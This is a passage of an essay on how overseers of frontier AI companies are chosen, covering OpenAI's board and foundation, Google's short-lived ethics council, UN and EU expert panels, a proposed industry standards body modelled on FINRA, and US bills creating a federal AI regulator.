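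The outgoing directors negotiated the new board with Altman, whom they had just dismissed. Adam D'Angelo, one of the outsiders who had voted against him, stayed on. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Altman and Brockman got no seats at first. The three directors hired a law firm to review the dismissal, and in March 2024 they added three more outsiders and returned Altman to the board. The review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to the dismissal.

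The replacement of OpenAI's board was lawful under the nonprofit's rules, since the old directors appointed the new ones. In practice, employees and investors could veto the choice, though no rule gave them that power. No published procedure or criteria governed the choice, and nobody consulted users or the wider public, whom the nonprofit existed to benefit. In the negotiations, the outgoing directors secured a seat for one of their own and kept Altman off the board for a few months.

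Fried and Reiter regard the episode as a warning about guardians nobody can overrule. But the directors' failure to explain themselves may have mattered as much as their power. Employees who had heard only that their chief executive lacked candour had little reason to support strangers against him. They also stood to lose money, because OpenAI's collapse would have ruined a planned sale of their shares. A full explanation might not have outweighed that, but it would at least have given the employees, and later the public, something to judge the directors by.

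The five questions don't cover part of what happened. The directors were formally secure, because nobody could remove them or cut their pay. But they lost within days, because the company would have been worthless without the staff who were threatening to leave. A founder should find out beforehand what the staff would do if the overseers used their strongest power.

### What two attorneys general required

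OpenAI later wanted a structure that would make it easier to raise money. Earlier plans would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out charitable grants. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could object because they supervise charities, and OpenAI gave up the idea of ending the nonprofit's control in May 2025. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The two officials let this go ahead on several conditions:

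- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove any of them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' profits.
- A safety and security committee, which belongs to the foundation, can require changes to safety measures. It can even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
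- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board and only observes meetings of the company's board.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

These conditions do better on the question of published rules than anything in OpenAI's earlier history, and the first and third give the foundation more power than Anthropic's Trust has. The foundation chooses all of OpenAI's directors, while the Trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven, and the foundation's committee can stop a release, which the trustees can't do.

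The conditions also let outsiders act if the company ignores its promises. Anthropic made no comparable agreement with a public official when it created the Trust. Under the 2023 terms, the company and certain large, long-standing stockholders could go to court to enforce the Trust, but people who might be harmed by an unsafe product could not. Two attorneys general are safer than one, given how political ambition affected Pennsylvania's attorney general in the Hershey case. But both are elected, and their successors may take less interest.

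### The same people on both boards

The foundation's directors still choose their own successors, and this arrangement is weak because most of them also direct the company. When the restructuring took effect, nearly every foundation director sat on both boards. They included Altman, the chief executive, who therefore had a vote in the body that can dismiss the board that employs him. Three of the four safety committee members were also company directors, so they may be asked to stop a product they have already approved on the company's board.

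OpenAI has slightly reduced the overlap between its two boards. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who may observe the company's board but not sit on it. His appointment appears to satisfy the requirement for two separate directors, about a month before the deadline. Christiano was one of Anthropic's first trustees and now helps oversee its main rival. He is well qualified for both posts, but his selection for both suggests that the companies are choosing from a small group, in which people who oversee one developer may know, or later work with, those who run another.

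OpenAI's way of funding its overseer is also less reassuring than Anthropic's. The foundation owns about 26% of the company, so most of its wealth depends on the share price of the business it is supposed to restrain. If it had to choose between halting a profitable model and funding medical research, it would face a conflict that Anthropic's trustees don't. OpenAI can reply that the stake gives the charity enormous sums for good works and lets the public share in the company's success, and both may be true. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the settlement is stronger than the earlier proposals, but she says of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

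The committee also has to step in to halt a model. Under OpenAI's safety rules, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If the committee does nothing, that decision stands. If the rules instead required the committee's consent before each major release, doing nothing would block the release, and a member with doubts could wait for better evidence.

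Outsiders can't easily tell how the committee uses its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped or delayed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Aprill similarly complains that the company as a whole has to publish very little. Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of a dangerous capability could help people misuse it. But the committee could publish the number of releases it had reviewed, delayed and stopped without revealing those details.

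Anthropic has kept its overseers further from the company's money and management, while OpenAI's overseers have stronger powers and are subject to better outside enforcement. Anthropic could fix some of its problems by giving the trustees a vote on major releases and letting an outside institution enforce the Trust. OpenAI's problems would be harder to fix, because most of the foundation's directors would have to give up one of their two seats.

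### Google's council, which lasted nine days

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on ethical questions about AI, such as the use of facial recognition. Google had chosen the eight members itself. They included philosophers, computer scientists, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year.

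One member withdrew within days. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James, citing her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Others objected to the drone executive because of the military uses of AI. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before it had met.

Google seems to have wanted a range of political opinion, a reasonable aim for a company with such varied users. A council with no conservatives might have drawn different complaints. James later wrote that she had wanted to help but had met with hostility. Google had published no criteria that could explain why these eight people belonged on the council, and it had not checked the names with the employees whose acceptance it turned out to need. It also had no procedure for deciding whether an objection to one member was justified. Some people would have seen weakness in any of its options, which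 were to drop James under pressure, keep her and face a revolt, or close the whole council.

Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier draw on failures like this in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023). They divide the design into five choices:

1. What the board is responsible for, from giving advice to overseeing particular decisions.
2. What its legal structure is, and whether it sits inside the company or outside it.
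3. Who sits on it, including how members join and leave.
4. How it makes decisions, and whether they bind the company.
5. What resources it has.

"How to Design an AI Ethics Board" lists options under each design choice and discusses how each would affect the board's ability to reduce risks, without recommending one design for every company. The choices depend on one another. For example, an advisory panel can do useful work with part-time members and a small budget, but a board that can block a product needs staff who can examine the product and a legal structure that keeps the company from ignoring the board's decision.

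The guide is for companies that have already decided to design a board themselves, so it doesn't settle what gives a company the right to choose its own overseers. It is more useful for deciding what to do first. Google had made the third choice, who the members would be, but left most of the others vague or minimal. Its council had no separate legal existence, no binding powers and only a few meetings a year. With so little else to examine, people judged the council almost entirely by its members.

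## Choosing public and industry-wide overseers for frontier AI

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee can each restrain only one company. If either blocked the release of a dangerous model, a rival could soon release a similar one, and managers can use that to argue against blocking it. A body covering the whole industry would weaken this argument, but it would be harder to set up because several companies, and probably several governments, would have to accept its members.

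### Two scientific panels that only advise

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The resolution set the selection rules before anyone applied. The Secretary-General would issue an open call and recommend a list of 40 people, and the Assembly would appoint them. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees could not serve, and the list had to balance regions and sexes. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might conflict with the work.

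More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN's AI panel. The UN's technology office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO reviewed the applications, and Secretary-General António Guterres sent a list of nominees to the General Assembly. The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Two Americans were on the list, but the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

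This process does well on the first two of the five questions about a convener's control, because outsiders could read the rule in advance and one office nominated members while another appointed them. But the Assembly voted on a complete list, so most of the choice lay with Guterres and the three offices that screened applicants, who accepted about one in 65.

American opposition would matter much more if the panel had power over companies. The panel's main task is to write a yearly report that summarises research on the risks and benefits of non-military AI, without telling governments what to do. It can't inspect models or demand documents. It can therefore work without the consent of the country where most of the leading developers are based, but an inspectorate probably could not.

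The European Union's scientific panel is closer to an enforcer. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission chooses up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. The experts must be independent of AI developers and publicly declare their interests, and the Commission must consider geographic and gender balance. The elected European Parliament and the member states' governments passed the law that gives the Commission this authority, so the founding problem hardly arises.

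If the experts suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the Commission a formal alert. The Commission then decides whether to demand information, test the model, order changes or fine the developer. The experts have none of these powers. The Commission also selects the experts and decides every two years whether to reappoint them, so an expert who raised unwelcome alerts might lose the position. Limiting experts to a single term would reduce this danger, and publishing each alert, with trade secrets removed, would make alerts harder for the Commission to ignore.

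### From a supervised watchdog to a private one

Neither panel can stop a company. In July 2026 the heads of three leading developers each proposed something stronger, but they disagreed about who should be in charge. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model, as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an international forum, led by the United States, to certify companies and countries. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body under federal supervision, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

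Under Hassabis's plan, a board of independent technical experts would review models, and industry would pay for the staff and computing power (Claims Journal (2026), *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*). Reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model. The White House drafted an executive order for a supervised body of this kind, but it did not win enough support within the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold (2026), *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

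Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to go ahead without the government. The news outlet The Information first reported their talks in September 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, and OpenAI confirmed them on 15 September. Nine days later, the outlet reported that the three companies hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but the reports did not mention any enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies do not appear to have launched it by early December.

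The September reports name possible leaders but give no rule for choosing a board. According to 李's Chinese account of the plan, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the working group was considering candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including two former White House technology officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano. The group had not yet approached some of them, and it was unclear which were still under consideration.

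Several of these people would bring expertise or standing, and a respected chair might persuade other developers to join. But if companies choose names first and write the rule later, they can write it to fit those names. Christiano would also have an unusual number of connections. Besides his roles overseeing Anthropic and OpenAI, he advises the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests frontier models.

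The same three companies founded the Frontier Model Forum with Microsoft in 2023 to develop safety practices. According to the Forum's *Our purpose*, the founding companies were to set up its charter, funding and executive board. That is acceptable for a forum in which companies share research, but less so for an authority that would decide which models need testing and who may audit them. Its founders could write standards that suit their own methods and make entry difficult for rivals. The working group expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of evaluations. Those developers would be exempt from the new rules for a time but would have had no part in writing them.

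### What American brokers' self-regulation depended on

The three companies' plan is weaker than FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulator, because it lacks government supervision. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations to police their own members, provided the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) registered each association and checked its rules. An existing industry group reorganised itself as the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, and registered the following year. Brokers provided the organisation, but its authority to discipline them came from Congress. A Lawfare article recommends combining industry organisation with government authority for AI too, because each company has reason to hold back only if its rivals must do the same.

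Congress also gave brokers a reason to join. Members could refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a firm that stayed out had to pay the same prices as the public. Since 1983 the law has required nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to such an association. The planned AI authority has no such incentive to offer and no law requiring membership, although cloud providers, insurers and large customers could give developers a similar reason to join by refusing to deal with those outside it.

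SEC supervision didn't prevent the industry from capturing NASD. The law required that members be fairly represented in choosing the directors, and people from the industry dominated the board for decades. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market who were coordinating their prices. As part of the settlement, NASD agreed to fill at least half of its board with people from outside the industry. A captured board probably wouldn't have made that change on its own. A private AI authority would have no equivalent of the SEC to force reform after a scandal.

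FINRA was formed in 2007, when NASD absorbed the regulatory work of the New York Stock Exchange. NASD's member firms, many of them small, had to vote on the change. Until then every firm could vote on all the elected seats. Under the new rules, small, medium and large firms would elect separate representatives, and governors from outside the industry would outnumber those within it. NASD promised each firm $35,000 if the merger went through, and about 64% of those voting approved. The SEC then approved the new bylaws.

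So the industry ratified a board it no longer controlled, but its leaders paid the voters to do so. NASD said the money represented savings from the merger. Even so, a founder should avoid offering ratifiers a payment that depends on a yes vote, because nobody can tell whether they supported the body or just wanted the money. The SEC's separate approval partly made up for this doubt about the NASD vote.

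In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not exercise government power without government supervision. An AI authority that relied on a statute would need a similar review. One that relied only on contracts would avoid this constitutional problem but could discipline only the companies that had signed them.

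### Who would choose a federal regulator

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would check the models | What else the government could do |
|---|---|---|
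| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that each advanced model would need before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Independent verification organisations | Little more, as the bill has no binding federal safety standards |

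The comparison doesn't cover who would appoint the regulator's head. An earlier draft from June, by two of the original sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, gives the clearest answer. It would have had the Commerce Secretary appoint CAISI's director and given CAISI $100 million a year (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). The president picks the Secretary with the Senate's consent, so the chain of appointment leads back to elected officials within two steps, which no private body can match.

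But this kind of appointment gives the director little formal independence. Unless the law fixes a term and limits removal, a president who wanted to spare one company or punish another could have the Secretary replace the director. The risk isn't remote, since *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) warns against relying on an executive branch it calls "capricious". A multi-member board with staggered terms and seats for both parties would be harder to control, but it would take longer to set up and could still fill with party loyalists.

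Drafters can also concentrate on powers and neglect the office that will use them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend a model, even one used only inside the company. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, criticised this version for defining so little of the office that would run the system. The first head of an undefined office has to write many of its rules, including the limits on their own power.

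### Evaluators inside the company, or licensed verifiers

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external use. That would make it harder for a company to control what its overseers see. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) also calls for examiners inside AI companies. The policy plan cites bank and nuclear supervision as precedents and notes that the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories.

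Evaluators in daily contact with a company's staff may come to see them as colleagues or future employers. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its resident inspectors after seven years at one plant. AI evaluators would probably need to move much sooner, perhaps every year or two, and to face a waiting period before taking a job with a developer. The regulator should assign them without asking the company whom it prefers.

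The other two bills rely on private verification organisations. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the government would license competing verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, argues that competition would let testing methods improve along with the science. This is plausible, since a single official method would soon go out of date. But it matters who chooses the verifier for each model.

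Suppose there are three licensed verifiers. One wrongly passes 90% of flawed models, and the other two each pass 30%. If the developer can choose, it may pick the lenient one, and a flawed model then has a 90% chance of passing. If the regulator draws the verifier by lot, the chance falls to 50%. The draw also removes a strict verifier's fear of losing customers. The lenient one still does harm, so the regulator would need to retest some approved models and revoke licences quickly.

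In early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the companies choose and pay these auditors, as the word "hire" suggests, the arrangement has the same weakness as letting a developer pick its verifier.

States may act before Congress does. A bill introduced in California in 2025 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and given certified developers some legal protection, but it did not pass that year. In November 2026, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended placing independent monitors in AI laboratories and giving the state power to cap AI self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Xavier Becerra, elected to succeed Newsom, promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations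 starting in January, as Hashim and colleagues reported. An elected attorney general or governor would have a clear right to choose the monitors, but local politics could influence the choice, as it did at the Hershey Trust.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a November 2026 statement from the British Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement for the G20 countries that would include independent checks. The countries would apparently negotiate who carries out the checks. A government that checked its own companies might protect them from foreign rivals, while a joint inspectorate would face the same American objections as the UN panel.

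### An illustrative design for an industry-wide body

The following design is an illustration that no one has adopted. It assumes that Congress has not yet created a regulator and that at least four leading developers are willing to sign a contract. The body would set testing standards, inspect companies and decide whether a frontier model may go into use, including inside the company that built it.

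1. Three scientific academies convene the body, for example those of the United States, Britain and India. They publish the charter and a timetable. The companies then sign a seven-year contract to open their records and obey the body's decisions, before anyone knows who the selectors or members will be. The academies' officers and the companies' staff may not hold seats.
2. The academies publish a pool of about 300 volunteers with relevant experience. Anyone who has worked for an AI developer or held its shares in the past three years is ineligible. Public lottery numbers determine the nine selectors, of whom no more than two may share an employer or a main funder.
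3. The selectors run an open search and appoint nine members. Six seats are for people who understand model testing, computer security, auditing or risk. Consumer groups, trade unions and civil liberties groups each propose several candidates for one of the other three seats. A company can object to a candidate only over a conflict of interest, and the academies rule on the objection within two weeks.
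4. Members serve single six-year terms, and three seats come up every two years. The first members draw lots for terms of two, four and six years. The academies draw new selectors for each round. An outside arbitration panel can remove a member for misconduct, but not for a decision.
5. The companies pay $750 million into a separate trust at the start, in proportion to their spending on computing. This covers five years at $150 million a year, half as much again as the June draft would have authorised for CAISI. A formula sets later payments.
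6. Within 18 months, 200 residents of the participating countries, drawn by lot, hear from supporters and critics and vote on the charter. If they reject it, the academies revise it and new selectors refill every seat. The existing members keep their powers until then, so a company gains nothing from a rejection or a delay.

Opening an investigation takes three of the nine votes, and approving a model takes five. A company would therefore need seven friendly members to prevent an investigation and five to get a dangerous model approved. If the body fails to decide within 60 days of receiving the records, the model stays out of use. The company can then ask an arbitrator to order a decision within two weeks, but the arbitrator can't approve the model.

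The academies would also ask legislatures to recognise the body and put a public regulator above it, as the SEC is above FINRA. This matters under American competition law because rivals that agree to hold back products risk lawsuits for collusion, even if their motives are good. Government supervision under a statute could protect the agreement. Until they have that protection, the companies would need legal advice and possibly the consent of the competition authorities, which could delay or weaken the contract.

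The design might still fail because the selectors are less independent than they look. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote in November 2026 that many safety groups privately agreed with a statement attacking Anthropic but felt unable to sign it without risking relationships or future funding. If 40% of a large pool depended on one funder, nine selectors drawn without a limit would have about a 27% chance of including at least five people who depend on that funder. The limit of two prevents this if volunteers declare their funding honestly, but it doesn't address friendships or the hope of a future grant. The academies could widen the pool with auditors, aviation investigators and drug regulators, who would know less about AI but depend less on the people who build it.

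It also does poorly on representation, which *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues any new structure must have, along with transparency and accountability. Most people whom frontier AI affects live outside the participating countries and would have no vote on the charter. The academies could invite more countries into the later assembly, but each addition would make agreement harder.

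Developers that don't sign are a more immediate danger. If Meta or a Chinese developer stayed outside and released a comparable model, the body's members would be under pressure to approve whatever the signatories had ready. Britain's press regulators show how easily an industry can avoid a carefully appointed body when staying outside has few consequences. Before the body launches, the conveners could ask governments, cloud providers and insurers to promise to deal only with developers that accept its inspections. Without several such promises, the body might do better to begin with inspections and published findings, and not take on the power to block models until a law covers every developer.

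The process may also be too slow. Drawing up the charter, collecting signatures and choosing the members would probably take at least nine months. The committee that picked the accounting trustees took only about five, but an established organisation had already written the rules. Hashim and colleagues quote Christiano as putting the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one-third on the current path. A founder who takes that estimate seriously could have the companies accept testing by CAISI from the day they sign. Once in office, the new members could adopt or replace CAISI's standards.
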